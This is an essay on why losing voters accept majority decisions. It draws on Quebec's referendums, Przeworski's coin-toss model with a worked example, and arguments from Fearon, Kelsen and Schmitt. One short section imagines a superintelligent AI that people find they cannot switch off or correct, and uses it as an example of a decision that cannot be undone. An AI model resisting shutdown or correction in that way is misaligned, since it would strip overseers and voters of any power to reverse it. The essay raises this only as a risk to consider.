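# Losers' consent: why people accept majority defeat, and what changes when decisions about AI cannot be undone

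## Losing a vote and accepting the result

Losers' consent is the willingness of people who lost a vote to treat the result as legitimate and binding. Political scientists study it because every election and referendum leaves many people living under a decision they voted against, and in a working democracy nearly all of them go along with it. The best-known explanation is that they expect another chance to win. That explanation is weaker when nobody can undo what the winners do, which may be the case for some decisions about artificial intelligence.

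In a referendum on 20 May 1980, the government of Quebec, Canada's mostly French-speaking province, asked voters for a mandate to negotiate what it called sovereignty-association. Quebec would make its own laws, levy its own taxes and run its own foreign relations, while keeping an economic union and a common currency with the rest of Canada. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Québec Referendum (1980)*, 59.56 percent voted No, on a turnout of more than 85 percent.

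René Lévesque, the premier who called Quebec's 1980 sovereignty referendum, had founded the governing Parti Québécois to bring sovereignty about. *Till the Next Time* (Lévesque, 1980) is an English translation of the speech he gave on the night he lost. He opened with what he took the crowd to be telling him, "until the next time," and said that this hurt more deeply than any other electoral defeat. He accused the federal side of a "scandalously immoral" campaign that had trampled on rules the Québécois had agreed among themselves, but then said that the victory of the No "has to be accepted".

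The losing side accepted the result even though it had won about 40 percent of the vote, its party ran the province, and its leader thought the other side had broken the rules. The party stayed in office without the mandate it had asked for, and within days it was again arguing that sovereignty would one day win a majority.

### What majority rule asks of the losers

Majority rule means that the option or party with more votes prevails and binds everyone, including those who voted against it. The political theorist Pasquale Pasquino (2011), in *The Nature and Limits of the Majority Principle*, shows how demanding this can be with an example from ancient Athens. If the assembly votes to send a fleet against Syracuse, the citizens who opposed the expedition must also board the ships, sail to Sicily and drown. Leaving the group is seldom a way out, since emigration is so difficult.

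Pasquino, like the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf before him, justifies majority rule by a narrow kind of equality. Each person's vote weighs the same, however thoughtful or foolish the preference behind it and however much the voter cares, so a lukewarm majority can defeat a desperate minority. The obvious alternative, unanimity, gives every member a veto, and in a large group that mostly means nothing changes. Majority rule is not the same as democracy, since an oligarchy could use it and the US Supreme Court does. Most constitutions put some matters beyond the power of a simple majority. Pasquino writes that a majority that could also dictate people's beliefs and religion would turn majority rule into "a suicide pact".

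An election chooses who will govern for a few years, whatever issues arise, while a referendum decides a single question. Pasquino warns against reading an election result as a verdict on any particular policy. The losers of an election know roughly when they can try again, but usually no law sets a date for repeating a referendum.

Quebec shows how far support for a party can diverge from support for its central policy. In April 1981, less than a year after losing its referendum on sovereignty, the Parti Québécois won the provincial election with 49.2 percent of the vote, over eight points more than in its previous victory. Some voters evidently wanted the party in office but did not want sovereignty. The next referendum on sovereignty was not held until 1995, and the party lost again, with 50.58 percent voting No. In October 2026 it returned to power with a minority government, having promised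 a third referendum. Yet Associated Press' *Quebec separatists vowing independence vote win an election* (2026) quotes Daniel Béland, a political scientist at McGill University, who put support for independence at only about 30 percent. The leader of the defeated governing party conceded, though her party had held 79 seats and risked losing every one.

Two weeks later Alberta, in western Canada, voted on whether to move to a binding referendum on leaving the country. About 75 percent preferred to stay, according to the preliminary count in CTV News' *I will honour this mandate* (2026). The premier, Danielle Smith, said she would not call another vote on separation while she held the office, but a successor could. Unlike the losers of an election, the separatists have no scheduled date for another vote and must wait for somebody in power to choose to reopen the matter.

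### Complying, accepting, being satisfied, agreeing

Losing voters may comply with a result, accept it as binding, be satisfied with it or agree with it, and these are different things. Compliance means obeying the result for any reason, including fear or the lack of an alternative. A person who pays a tax only because the tax office would otherwise take it out of their wages is complying. Accepting a result as binding goes further, because the person thinks they ought to go along with it even if they could get away with refusing. Satisfaction is how content someone is with the result or with the system that produced it. Agreement means thinking that the majority chose correctly.

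These often occur without one another. Lévesque complied and accepted the result, though he was plainly miserable and thought the majority had made a mistake. He told the crowd to accept it too, but never to lose sight of the goal. Majority rule did not require him to change his mind. Conversely, someone may be delighted with a new law and still deny that it binds anyone because they believe officials rigged the vote.

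The most important distinction here is between complying with a result and accepting it. *Losing the vote, losing the faith*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, describes the crowd that attacked the US Capitol in January 2021 to stop the certification of Joe Biden's victory, and the supporters of Jair Bolsonaro who stormed government buildings in Brasília two years later. These people refused even to comply. But a person can believe that the other side stole an election and still go to work, pay taxes and stop at red lights. Judged only by behaviour, that person would be in the same group as Lévesque. The Loop's definition of losers' consent therefore specifies that the losers accept the result *voluntarily*.

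Researchers blur some of these distinctions too, partly because acceptance is hard to measure. *Losers' Consent in a Deliberative Assembly*, by Blais, Daoust and colleagues, reports on about a hundred residents of a Montreal suburb who spent a weekend in 2023 debating and voting on changes to local elections. The paper starts from an earlier definition, under which losers must overcome their bitterness and be willing to accept the outcome, but it measures consent by how satisfied participants were with the conduct of the assembly. Participants could be satisfied with the weekend for other reasons, such as the free lunches the researchers say they appreciated, without thinking that the votes bound anybody. The assembly had no mandate, so the losers did not have to comply with any decision.

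Nadeau, Bélanger and Atikcan came closer to measuring acceptance of a result in their study of the 2016 referendum in which Britain voted to leave the European Union. They asked whether the government should accept the result and leave, or reject it and hold a second referendum. They used the answers to separate "graceful" losers from "sore" ones, and measured satisfaction with democracy separately. But respondents had to choose between accepting the result and holding another vote, and some people would want both, as Lévesque did when he accepted the first vote and wanted a second.

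In political philosophy, "consent" often means agreement given in advance. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued in *Second Treatise of Government* that people come under political authority by agreeing to join a community in which "the majority have a right to act and conclude the rest", where "conclude" means "bind". That agreement covers every later vote. Losers' consent, by contrast, is a person's acceptance of a particular result they opposed, given after the vote, and they may withhold it the next time.

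Politicians sometimes appeal both to the consent people gave before a vote and to their acceptance of the result afterwards. East Lothian Council's *Scottish Independence Referendum* (2014) gives the national count in Scotland's September 2014 referendum as 1,617,989 for Yes and 2,001,926 for No. Alex Salmond, the first minister, who had led the campaign for independence, conceded early the next morning. The Herald reported that he reminded his side that the referendum had been "an agreed and consented process", then said he accepted the verdict and called on all of Scotland to do the same.

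Few voters say publicly that they accept a defeat. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, notes that losers can consent implicitly as well as explicitly. Implicit consent is hard to study because from the outside it looks the same as compliance.

### Why defeat is bearable

Salmond added the qualification that Scotland had decided "not at this stage" to become independent. Like Lévesque's "until the next time", the phrase hints at the standard explanation of why losers accept defeat.

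On this account, people can accept losing because the loss is temporary. The winners must face the voters again in a few years, and today's losers may win then. Refusing to obey could bring prison or violence, or wreck the elections that the losers hope to win. Waiting means some years under a government they dislike, but it is the better choice if their chances next time are decent.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski is the person most associated with this idea. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for a general audience, explained in a 2023 summary of his thinking that when democracy works well, the rules are predictable and everyone knows another election is coming, but nobody can know who will win it. According to the article, accepting defeat is most puzzling when the loser is the sitting government, which appears to control the army and the rest of the state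 but hands them over anyway.

The idea that people accept defeat more easily when it is temporary is much older than the research on it. In his *First Inaugural Address*, delivered in March 1861, Abraham Lincoln described the majority that deserves to rule as one "always changing easily, with deliberate changes of popular opinions and sentiments". He was addressing the losing side, after several slave-holding states had responded to his election by declaring that they were leaving the Union. Lincoln told the dissatisfied that they still had the old Constitution and their own laws, that his administration had no immediate power to change either, and that they would lose nothing valuable by taking time. The Civil War began the following month. Perhaps the secessionists did not expect the majority to return to their side, or cared too much about slavery to leave it to later elections. Telling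 people that a defeat is temporary does not help if they do not believe it or cannot bear to wait.

Leaders have also argued that losers should accept defeat because the two sides must go on living together. Lévesque reminded his supporters that "tomorrow we have to continue to live together". Lincoln made a similar point when he said that North and South, unlike a divorced couple, could not move away from each other.

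### When there is nothing left to repeal

The hope of winning later matters only if the losers can still win what they care about. Suppose a legislature raises income tax, and a household that voted against the governing party pays 500 dollars a year more. Four years later the other side wins and repeals the increase. The household has lost 2,000 dollars for good, but the extra tax has ended, and it could see from the start roughly how much it might lose.

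Pasquino uses the Athenian vote for the Syracuse expedition only to show that a majority binds its opponents. The same vote is also an example of a decision that a later majority could not undo. The week after the fleet was destroyed, the assembly could have reversed its decision and thrown out everyone who had argued for sailing, but that would not have brought back any of the lost rowers.

Votes on independence fall somewhere between the tax and the fleet, and a Yes is harder to reverse than a No. A No leaves the question open, as it has in Quebec since 1980. If Quebec had voted Yes and the government had carried out independence, the losers could not have reversed it just by winning another vote in Quebec, because the rest of Canada would also have had to agree to take Quebec back. The 1980 plan partly allowed for this, since a Yes would only have opened negotiations, and the government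 had promised a second referendum on their outcome before any change of status.

Much of what governments decide about AI can be reversed, like the tax. A later majority can cancel a subsidy for data centres or repeal a rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines. Other decisions, like the one about the fleet, cannot be undone. If a government allows a company to publish the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that make the trained system work), anyone can then copy and run them. The next government can withdraw the permission but cannot collect the copies.

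The largest case is superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If a majority voted to let a company build one over the objections of a large minority, and people then found they could not switch it off or correct it, the next election might still take place on schedule. The minority might even win, but winning would give them no power over the system they had voted against. People disagree about how likely this is, but the prospect of another election would not console a voter who expects it to happen.

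## Przeworski's argument that losers comply because they may win later

Adam Przeworski published the best-known version of the argument in 1991, soon after communist governments fell in Eastern Europe. In *Democracy*, the opening chapter of his book *Democracy and the Market*, he described democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections". People with conflicting interests compete under rules that periodically produce winners and losers. The winners' decisions bind everybody until somebody changes them under the same rules. Meanwhile the losers keep the right to run again, bargain over new laws, lobby officials and go to court.

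Przeworski wrote in 1991, as quoted by Good Authority, that a democracy has become secure when "all the losers want to do is to try again". He attributes their patience to self-interest. In the abstract of *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results?* he calls cultural explanations of compliance "highly unlikely" and argues that rational choice is enough to explain it.

Przeworski states the puzzle most plainly in *How Democracy Works*, a chapter of his 2019 book *Crises of Democracy*. If two people want the same thing and a rule awards it to one of them, why would the other obey the rule? He answers that elections give people hope, which makes them patient. Many Americans thought the 2000 presidential election was a disaster, but they knew there would be another in 2004. When that one went even worse for them, they looked to 2008, and the country that had twice elected George W.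 Bush elected Barack Obama.

Przeworski tries to explain why losers comply with a result rather than why they accept it. He rejects the idea that voting creates a duty to respect the outcome. People who comply for the reasons he gives might also think the result binds them, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

### The coin toss

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), Przeworski argues that the prospect of taking turns in office can keep the peace by itself, even without voting. He asks the reader to imagine that a coin, which need not be fair, decides who governs. On heads the incumbents stay, and on tails they leave. The winners move into the presidential palace and take as much for themselves and their supporters as the constitution allows, leaving the rest to the losers. When their term is up, they toss the coin again.

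Nobody in this country has an electoral reason to govern well, because doing so doesn't improve their odds. Both sides may still prefer the coin toss to a civil war. The losers might gain in the short run by rebelling, but they do better by waiting if they have a good enough chance of winning later tosses and those wins are worth enough. The winners would like to end the tosses permanently, but that could start a violent revolt. They may do better by risking office and having a chance to win it back if they lose.

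The 1999 essay models this as a pie divided anew each term. The winners take a share x, which is more than half, and the losers get 1 − x. The incumbent wins the next toss with probability e. Each side compares what it can expect from fighting with what it can expect, over this term and all later ones, if the tosses go on forever. If both sides expect more from the tosses, accepting the results is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course while the other does not. Przeworski calls the arrangement self-enforcing because it needs no outside power to uphold it.

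### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how patient the losers can be. The pie is worth 1 in each term, and the winners take 0.7 and the losers 0.3. People care somewhat less about the future than the present. With a discount factor of 0.9, something worth 1 next term is worth 0.9 today, and something worth 1 the term after that is worth 0.81. Keeping the whole pie forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

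Suppose the losers have a 45 percent chance of permanently taking the whole pie, worth 10, if they fight. That chance is worth 4.5. Deaths, destruction or jail terms from the fighting subtract 0.5, so rebellion is worth 4.

To find what compliance is worth, call the value of being in office W and the value of being out of office L. Someone in office gets 0.7 now. After the next toss they are still in office with probability e, and out with probability 1 − e. For someone out of office the probabilities are the other way round:

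W = 0.7 + 0.9 × [e × W + (1 − e) × L]

L = 0.3 + 0.9 × [(1 − e) × W + e × L]

Adding the two lines gives W + L = 1 + 0.9 × (W + L), so W + L = 10. Between them the two sides always hold the whole pie. Subtracting the second line from the first gives W − L = 0.4 + 0.9 × (2e − 1) × (W − L), which rearranges to W − L = 0.4 / (1.9 − 1.8e). The losers have half of what remains after taking this gap away from 10:

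L = 5 − 0.2 / (1.9 − 1.8e)

With a fair coin, e is 0.5, the fraction is 0.2 divided by 1, and compliance is worth 4.8 to the losers, which is more than the 4 they would expect from fighting.

| Chance that the incumbent wins again | Average wait for the losers' next win | Value of complying | Value of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 elections | 4.80 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 4 elections | 4.64 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 elections | 4.29 | 4 |
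| 0.944 | 18 elections | 4.00 | 4 |
| 1 | never | 3.00 | 4 |

In this example, losers do better by complying until 0.2 / (1.9 − 1.8e) reaches 1, which happens when 1.8e is 1.7 and e is about 0.94. If the incumbent has a 90 percent chance of winning each time, losers can expect to wait ten elections, or forty years if terms last four years, and they still do better by waiting. A small chance of winning later is worth much more to them than none, since they lose only about half a point when the incumbent's chance rises from 50 to 90 percent, but almost 1.3 points when it rises from 90 percent to certainty.

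Whether losers comply also depends on how much the winners take. If each election is a fair coin toss, the winners can take the entire pie and the losers will still comply, because their own turn to take everything will come soon enough. If incumbents win 90 percent of the time, the losers will tolerate a winners' share of up to 0.78. If incumbents always win, the limit drops to 0.6. Przeworski describes the same trade-off in *How Democracy Works*, where losers wait as long as the winners' policies are not too extreme or the losers' chances of winning next time are good enough.

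People act on their estimate of e, since nobody can look up its true value. Good Authority describes how this could make a democracy unravel. If one party's leader encourages a crowd to overturn an election, the rival party may conclude that it will never win again once that leader is back in power. It then has less reason to follow the rules, which confirms the first party's fears, and the cycle worsens. In the worked example, this could happen without any change in law or policy if the losers raised their estimate of e from 0.5 to 0.95.

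Some theorists argue that nobody would enter a contest whose result they would refuse, because rivals would foresee the refusal and not bother to compete. Przeworski replies that people can't predict outcomes exactly. A group may compete because it expects to gain something, then lose and find that it could do better by using force. The winners may have sincerely believed that the defeat would be tolerable.

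### Why the winners hold back

In the example, being in office is worth 10 minus the value of the losers' position, which comes to 5.2 with a fair coin. An incumbent who could cancel all future tosses without resistance would keep 0.7 forever, worth 7. But the losers would then be better off fighting. The incumbent would have a 55 percent chance of winning, and if they too lost 0.5 by fighting, they would end up with 5 on average. So even a completely selfish incumbent prefers the fair coin to a war.

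That incumbent can do better still by biasing the election. In his 1999 essay, Przeworski lets incumbents choose both their share and their chance of re-election, with no fixed rules to stop them. He argues that if rebellion would hurt both sides enough, incumbents will still not take everything, because they would rather govern with some moderation than provoke a revolt. On the numbers above, an incumbent with a 70 percent share does best by raising the chance of re-election to just under 0.94, where office is worth almost 6.

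This isn't very reassuring, because in this account incumbents push until the losers are about to revolt, and nobody can measure where that point is. An incumbent who overestimates the losers' patience provokes a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

Incumbents can also approach that point slowly. In *Democracy* (2024), a set of slides with the same title as the 1991 chapter, Przeworski describes how democracies now tend to decay as governments gradually build up their electoral advantage and their freedom to make policy as they like. His examples include Venezuela, Hungary, India and Turkey. In terms of the coin toss, both e and x rise gradually, so there may be no single day on which the losers can tell that waiting is no longer worthwhile.

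Przeworski described the opposition's problem in Gultasli's interview, *Professor Przeworski* (2026). These governments come to power by winning elections, so people who protest immediately look like the ones refusing to accept a result. By the time everyone sees the threat, the government may be strong enough to crush the opposition. The worked example leaves out this problem because it assumes that both sides know the odds and that the losers can fight as effectively next term as this one.

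### Paper stones

Real countries hold votes, and Przeworski thinks that voting does something a coin toss does not. In the 1999 essay he describes voting as the imposition of "a will over a will". When the arguments have run out, some people must act against their own reasons because the other side has more votes. A vote also shows how many people are on each side, and he compares it to "flexing muscles". If everyone is about equally strong or equally armed, the count is a rough forecast of who would win a war.

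Przeworski borrows the phrase "paper stones" for ballots from Friedrich Engels, but the idea behind it is older. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and philosopher, thought societies adopted majority rule to keep the peace, because it put authority where the force already lay. James Bryce, a British politician and historian writing in 1921, described democracy as rule by the majority where the voters make up most of the inhabitants, so that their physical force roughly matches their voting power.

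The losers learn from the vote count how many people they would be fighting if they rebelled, and the winners learn how many might resist if they took too much or cancelled the next election. Dictators don't get this information from elections, which is one reason they need secret police.

In the worked example, the losers thought they had a 45 percent chance of winning a fight. If a crushing defeat at the polls persuades them that the chance is only 35 percent, fighting is worth 3, and they will comply even if their chance of ever governing is close to zero. If they instead lose narrowly and conclude that they have an even chance of winning a fight, fighting is worth 4.5, and they stop complying once the incumbent's chance of re-election passes 83 percent. So the winners have to be more careful after a close election than after a landslide, even if the law gives them the same powers.

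Votes forecast who would win a fight only if the side with more voters also has more soldiers and weapons, and Przeworski admits that the forecast fails once professionals fight wars. He thinks votes remain useful even then, because they still show who would mutiny and over what.

Elections are also likely to be in trouble when a group is much stronger by force than at the polls. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, modeled a version of Przeworski's 1991 argument in which a rich party and a poor party can each hold elections or try to seize power for good. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006), he finds that elections last only if each side's chance of winning them is close enough to its chance of winning by force. The more a fight would destroy, the bigger the gap can be. Suppose the rich control the army and would succeed in a coup 80 percent of the time, but would win only 30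 percent of elections. By Fearon's formula, they would prefer elections only if a coup would destroy more than 62 percent of everything there is to share.

### Why not just toss a coin?

Fearon had worked with Przeworski on the analysis behind the 1999 essay, but by 2006 he thought that this line of argument failed to explain why anyone would hold an election. He objects that if elections exist to let two sides take turns in power, an actual coin toss would work better. The parties could weight the coin to match their chances in a war, which they can't do with an electorate.

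He then argues that the two sides could do without the coin as well. If they can divide the benefits of government and both dislike risk, each would rather have a fixed share than gamble on the whole. In the worked example, one side could rule permanently, keep 55 percent of the benefits and give the other side 45 percent every term. This would be worth 5.5 to the rulers and 4.5 to the others, and both would be better off than if they fought. The threat of a revolt would make the rulers keep the deal, with no need for ballots, campaigns or handovers.

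Przeworski raised this difficulty himself in 1999, when he asked why people would subject power to a lottery if they could agree on the division that a war would have produced. His answer is that no contract with a ruler can cover everything that might come up. Somebody has to decide what the contract leaves out, and he calls this power residual control. A ruler who holds it permanently can use it to grow stronger and weaken everyone else, and can't credibly promise not to. So rivals write down what they can in a constitution and let power over the rest pass back and forth.

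Suppose the permanent ruler who promised 45 percent uses a few years of residual control to promote loyal generals and shut down hostile newspapers, which raises the ruler's chance of winning a fight from 55 to 80 percent. Rebellion is now worth only 1.5 to the other side, the same as getting 15 percent of the pie each term. So the ruler can cut their share from 45 percent to just over 15 without starting a revolt.

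This convincingly explains why rivals would refuse to put one side in charge permanently, but not why they vote. Tossing a coin would pass residual control back and forth just as well, and Fearon replies that elections are "bizarrely elaborate and ineffectual" if they are only a way of randomising.

In Fearon's own explanation, each citizen knows how they are doing under the government but not whether enough others are unhappy for a protest to succeed, and nobody wants to protest alone. A fixed election date helps because if the government cancels the vote or blatantly rigs it, everyone sees this at once and knows that everyone else has seen it. The result also combines what millions of people privately know about how the government has performed. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, reach a similar conclusion about the legal threshold for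 winning. If people expect each other to protest against any leader who falls below it and stays in office, a leader who loses will step down without a protest. In their model, this tends to work when election results are informative and citizens are not too polarised.

These accounts are closer to Przeworski's paper stones than to his coin toss, because in all of them people learn from a vote what others would do. Fearon's objection also leaves the losers' side of the argument mostly intact. Once a country holds elections, for whatever reason, people who have lost one can still conclude that they would do better to wait for the next one.

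### How rarely power has changed hands

If losers accept defeat because they expect a turn later, the first handover should be the hardest, because nobody has yet seen anyone get their turn. Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, looked at about 3,000 elections held since 1788. The first change of governing party through an election took place in the United States in 1801. As of 2008, sixty-eight countries, including China and Russia, had never had one. According to his 2024 slides, power has changed hands through 555 elections and 320 coups since the Second World War.

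A ruler deciding whether to hold a free election for the first time risks losing more than a share of resources, because the opposition may want to imprison or kill them. Przeworski once told a reformer in Poland's communist government that the government would lose a competitive election, and the man replied that the important thing was "what we would lose". Przeworski compares giving up power for the first time to letting go of a trapeze without knowing whether anyone will catch you.

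Rulers who have seen their predecessors survive a defeat have less to fear from losing, and the figures are consistent with this. On average, countries held nine elections before their first alternation, then 3.4 more before the second and 2.3 more before the third. The risk that elections would break down also fell with each alternation. Elections broke down in Chile in 1973 after five alternations and in Italy in 1922 after six, but in no country after more than six. Counting the Vichy regime, which replaced French democracy after the German invasion of 1940, would raise that maximum to nine.

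Some of this pattern would probably appear even if nobody learned anything. A country reaches its seventh alternation only if its elections survived the first six, so the countries with long records are bound to include those that were safest from the start. Przeworski's explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from these counts how much of the safety came from practice.

### Wealth and the stakes

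Przeworski's best-known figures relate a country's income to how long its democracy lasts. They come from work he published with Fernando Limongi and others in 1996 and 1997, and the 1999 essay gives incomes in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. Where income per head was below 1,000 dollars, a democracy could expect to last about eight years, with roughly a one-in-eight chance of falling in any given year. Between 1,001 and 2,000 dollars, it could expect to last eighteen years. No democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, at 6,055 dollars. In 2026 he told Gultasli that Thailand, at a slightly higher income, was the only exception since.

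Income alone doesn't determine whether democracy lasts. Przeworski (2004) points out that India became a lasting democracy in 1947 with an income per head of 556 dollars, while a dictatorship survived in Singapore at 18,300 dollars.

Wealth could make losers more willing to comply in two ways. First, as Przeworski notes in his 2024 slides, money matters less to people the more of it they have. A tax rise of 200 dollars a year hurts a household living on 1,000 dollars a year far more than one living on 40,000, so the same election result hurts less in a rich country. Second, people in a rich country have more to lose from a fight. *Democracy as an equilibrium* (Przeworski 2005) models parties that propose ways of redistributing income, see the election result, and then either comply or start a struggle for dictatorship. Because turning against democracy puts too much at stake in rich societies,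 the winners there can redistribute more before the losers rebel. The threat of rebellion limits redistribution, and Przeworski concludes that democracy can last without a constitution to impose those limits.

In the coin-toss example, if the cost of fighting rises from 0.5 to 1.5, rebellion is worth only 3. The losers will then comply however small their chance of winning, because even permanent defeat leaves them no worse off than a war would. The hope of governing again has almost nothing to do with their compliance.

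Some other patterns in the 1999 essay fit the idea that people need a real chance of taking office. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. They were most stable when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two. Parliamentary democracies had an expected life of seventy-two years, and presidential ones twenty-one. Przeworski thinks this is because presidents seldom lose elections. Two out of three of those who were allowed to run again and did so won, and most presidents left office only because of term limits. He adds that all these factors matter much less than income.

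The stakes can also be too low. If policy stays the same whoever wins, people may decide that elections are pointless, he argues in *How Democracy Works*. This may be one reason why, in Democracy Paradox's *Adam Przeworski Asks Who Decides What is Democratic* (2025), he called democracy's failure to reduce inequality its biggest disappointment. The opposite danger is that some groups lose a great deal, see little chance of winning later, and come to regard their losses as permanent. He worries particularly about decisions that change who will have power in future, since these are hard to reverse. Loosening labour law, for example, may or may not reduce unemployment, but it weakens the unions, which are the most likely to campaign for changing the law back.

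Losers may also need to win something between elections. Przeworski reports data from Saiegh, a political scientist who compared how often legislatures passed their governments' bills with how often riots broke out. In democracies, riots were more common where legislatures passed almost none of the government's bills or all of them than in between. Przeworski takes this to mean that the opposition needs a real say in policy and the government needs to be able to govern. Other things could explain the pattern. For example, a crisis might well cause both a paralysed parliament and riots.

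### The American exception

In his recent work, Przeworski still argues that losers can wait for another chance to win. In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* (2024), which he calls his second thoughts on *Crises of Democracy*, he writes that as long as democracy survives, "defeats are always temporary". He refuses to call the rise of far-right parties a threat to democracy if voters can still remove them. In 2026 he told Gultasli that he saw no worldwide crisis of democracy, and pointed out that governments accused of undermining it had lost elections in Poland and Hungary. He did think the stakes of elections had risen, and he made an exception for the United States, where he said democracy was "truly in danger".

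The United States is a difficult exception for Przeworski because it is very rich and has a longer record of alternation than any other country. In his 2025 diary, reposted under the title *Neither my analytical nor statistical results equip me to understand*, he wrote that under his own statistical model, the chance of American democracy dying in any one year was 1 in 1.8 million. In an entry from that February, published in *Two days in Adam Przeworski's Diary* (2025), he wrote that after fifty years of studying political regimes he could find neither a category nor a precedent for what was happening. According to Real Progress' *Democracy Is in Danger, and Not Only in the United States* (2026), he has since acknowledged in a new paper that he was wrong about the country, and called it a "black swan".

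The statistics may have measured the risk of coups rather than the main threat to democracies today. AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy* points out that the research which found rich, old democracies to be the safest dates from the era of coups, whereas elected leaders now dismantle democracies from the inside. The link between income and survival has held up better for outright collapse. *Why Democracies Survive*, a Journal of Democracy essay on breakdowns between 1920 and 2019, concludes that affluent democracies remain very likely to endure, with a few exceptions such as Turkey.

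The coin-toss argument holds up better than the statistics because it never implied that a rich country was safe from its own government. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because people who would lose a lot by fighting will accept worse odds and a smaller share before they resist. That gives an elected government more room to tilt the next election.

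## Whether the chance of winning later is a good reason to accept defeat

Przeworski's argument explains why people who lose an election usually comply, but it does not show that they ought to accept the result. In the worked example, losers with no chance of ever governing still complied if fighting would harm them enough. A government could increase that harm by hiring more riot police. Its opponents would then have a stronger incentive to obey, but the government would have no better claim to their obedience.

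The model also sets too low a standard for strong losers. Under the model, a party backed by the army has no reason to accept a fair defeat if it would do better by a coup, though most people would say it should step aside anyway.

The chance of winning later could still be a moral reason to accept defeat if it makes the arrangement fair between the two sides. Voters who would have expected their opponents to obey if the vote had gone the other way can hardly refuse to obey when they lose. But this argument applies only if the vote could have gone the other way, because a group that was certain to lose, and is certain to lose next time, never stood to gain from its opponents' obedience.

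### Simmel on why the minority gives way

Assemblies have not always let majorities bind everyone. In *The Sociology of Georg Simmel*, an English collection of the German sociologist's writings, Simmel writes that medieval English noblemen who had opposed a tax, or missed the debate on it, often refused to pay. In the Polish parliament, one dissenting voice could block a decision. Simmel points out that unanimity protects the minority by letting it impose its will on everyone else. The kings of Spain easily suppressed the assembly of Aragon, where until 1592 a single member could block any decision.

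Simmel thought that minorities submit to majorities for one of two different reasons. One is that the many are stronger than the few, which is the idea behind Przeworski's "paper stones". A minority that yields for this reason only complies with the decision.

Alternatively, the minority may submit because it believes the majority speaks for the whole group. In an earlier essay, *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology*, Simmel explains this as an assumption that the majority is more likely than the minority to know what the group as a whole wants. People who think this way are obeying their own community rather than their opponents, so they can accept defeat without expecting to win later.

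Simmel admitted that a group with a will of its own is a somewhat mystical notion. The idea also fails when people disagree about who belongs to the group. A Quebec separatist, for example, will reject a decision made by Canada as a whole because they think Canada is the wrong group to make it.

### Kelsen and Schmitt on the minority's chance

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist who defended parliamentary democracy between the world wars, based his argument for majority rule on individual freedom and rejected the idea of a group will, according to Lagerspetz's *Kelsen on Democracy and Majority Decision*. For Kelsen, people are politically free to the extent that the law matches what they want. Since people disagree, no law can match what everybody wants, but under majority rule fewer than half have to live under a law they don't want. If a new law needed 75 percent of the votes, just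 under 75 percent of voters could want a change and not get it.

People also change their minds, so a law that had a majority five years ago may not have one now. The only way to find out is to let its opponents campaign against it and then vote again. Kelsen concluded that majority decisions must be revocable and that the minority must be free to become the majority. In Przeworski's model, the losers' chance of winning later makes defeat bearable, whereas for Kelsen it is part of what entitles the winners to rule, because without it a past majority would be ruling over the present one. The chance to reverse a decision also protects the winners, since some of them will come to regret their vote.

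Kelsen also tried to derive democracy from relativism, the view that no political opinion is objectively better than another. Lagerspetz rejects this argument, because if relativism were true, the opinion that everyone's vote should count equally would be no better than its opposite. The argument from freedom does not need relativism. But under it the minority has only a legal opportunity to win, and some minorities could try for a century without success. Kelsen answered that parliaments usually bargain, so the minority gets part of what it wants. Lagerspetz objects that nothing forces parties to bargain. After the 1932 elections in Weimar Germany, the Nazis and the Communists together held a majority of seats and preferred deadlock to any compromise.

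Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who despised parliamentary democracy and joined the Nazi party in 1933, thought a legal opportunity to win later was not enough. In *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932) he argued that a state in which 51 percent can make any law they like may demand obedience from the other 49 percent only if every party has an equal chance of winning a majority. Without that equal chance, he argued, the majority party becomes the state itself.

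Schmitt thought that no parliamentary state could keep this promise. The party in office decides what counts as a threat to public order, people have to obey its commands while the courts are still considering them, and it can influence which rival parties are legal. These advantages resemble what Przeworski calls residual control. If the state admits a party that intends to end elections, that party may win and end them, but banning it denies it an equal chance. Schmitt concluded that majority voting makes sense only among people who already agree on the essentials.

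The dilemma is real, but Schmitt's conclusion doesn't follow. Kelsen's principle already rules out a dictatorship that a majority votes for, because nobody could then check whether the majority still wanted it. So a party can have a right to compete for power without a right to end the competition. Somebody still has to judge which parties mean to end it, and may judge dishonestly. Germany made the opposite mistake and let such a party govern. The Nazis took office legally in January 1933 and had outlawed every other party by mid-July.

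"Equal chance" is also too strong if it means an equal probability of winning. A party with 4 percent support is less likely to win than one with 40 percent, and that is not unjust if the smaller party has simply failed to persuade people.

### Whether voting creates a duty

In his 1999 essay, Przeworski is unpersuaded by the view, held by some theorists, that taking part in a vote creates a duty to respect its result. He knows of no evidence that taking part makes people comply. Against the moral claim, he cites Kelsen's remark that the majority's right to prevail does not follow merely from assuming that no individual counts more than another.

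Przeworski is right that taking part in a vote is a poor basis for a duty to accept the result. Many people vote only to protect themselves from what others might do, and it would be strange if those who stayed at home were free to ignore the law. Simmel held that anyone who votes accepts the result in practice unless they leave the group beforehand, but few voters can leave their country.

Kelsen's remark does not give Przeworski's argument enough support. Kelsen said that equality alone does not justify majority rule, and he then added freedom as a second premise. Other philosophers think the duty holds whether or not one voted, because of what it would mean to override one's fellow citizens. Przeworski himself makes at least one moral assumption, since he takes it as obvious that people should want to avoid bloodshed.

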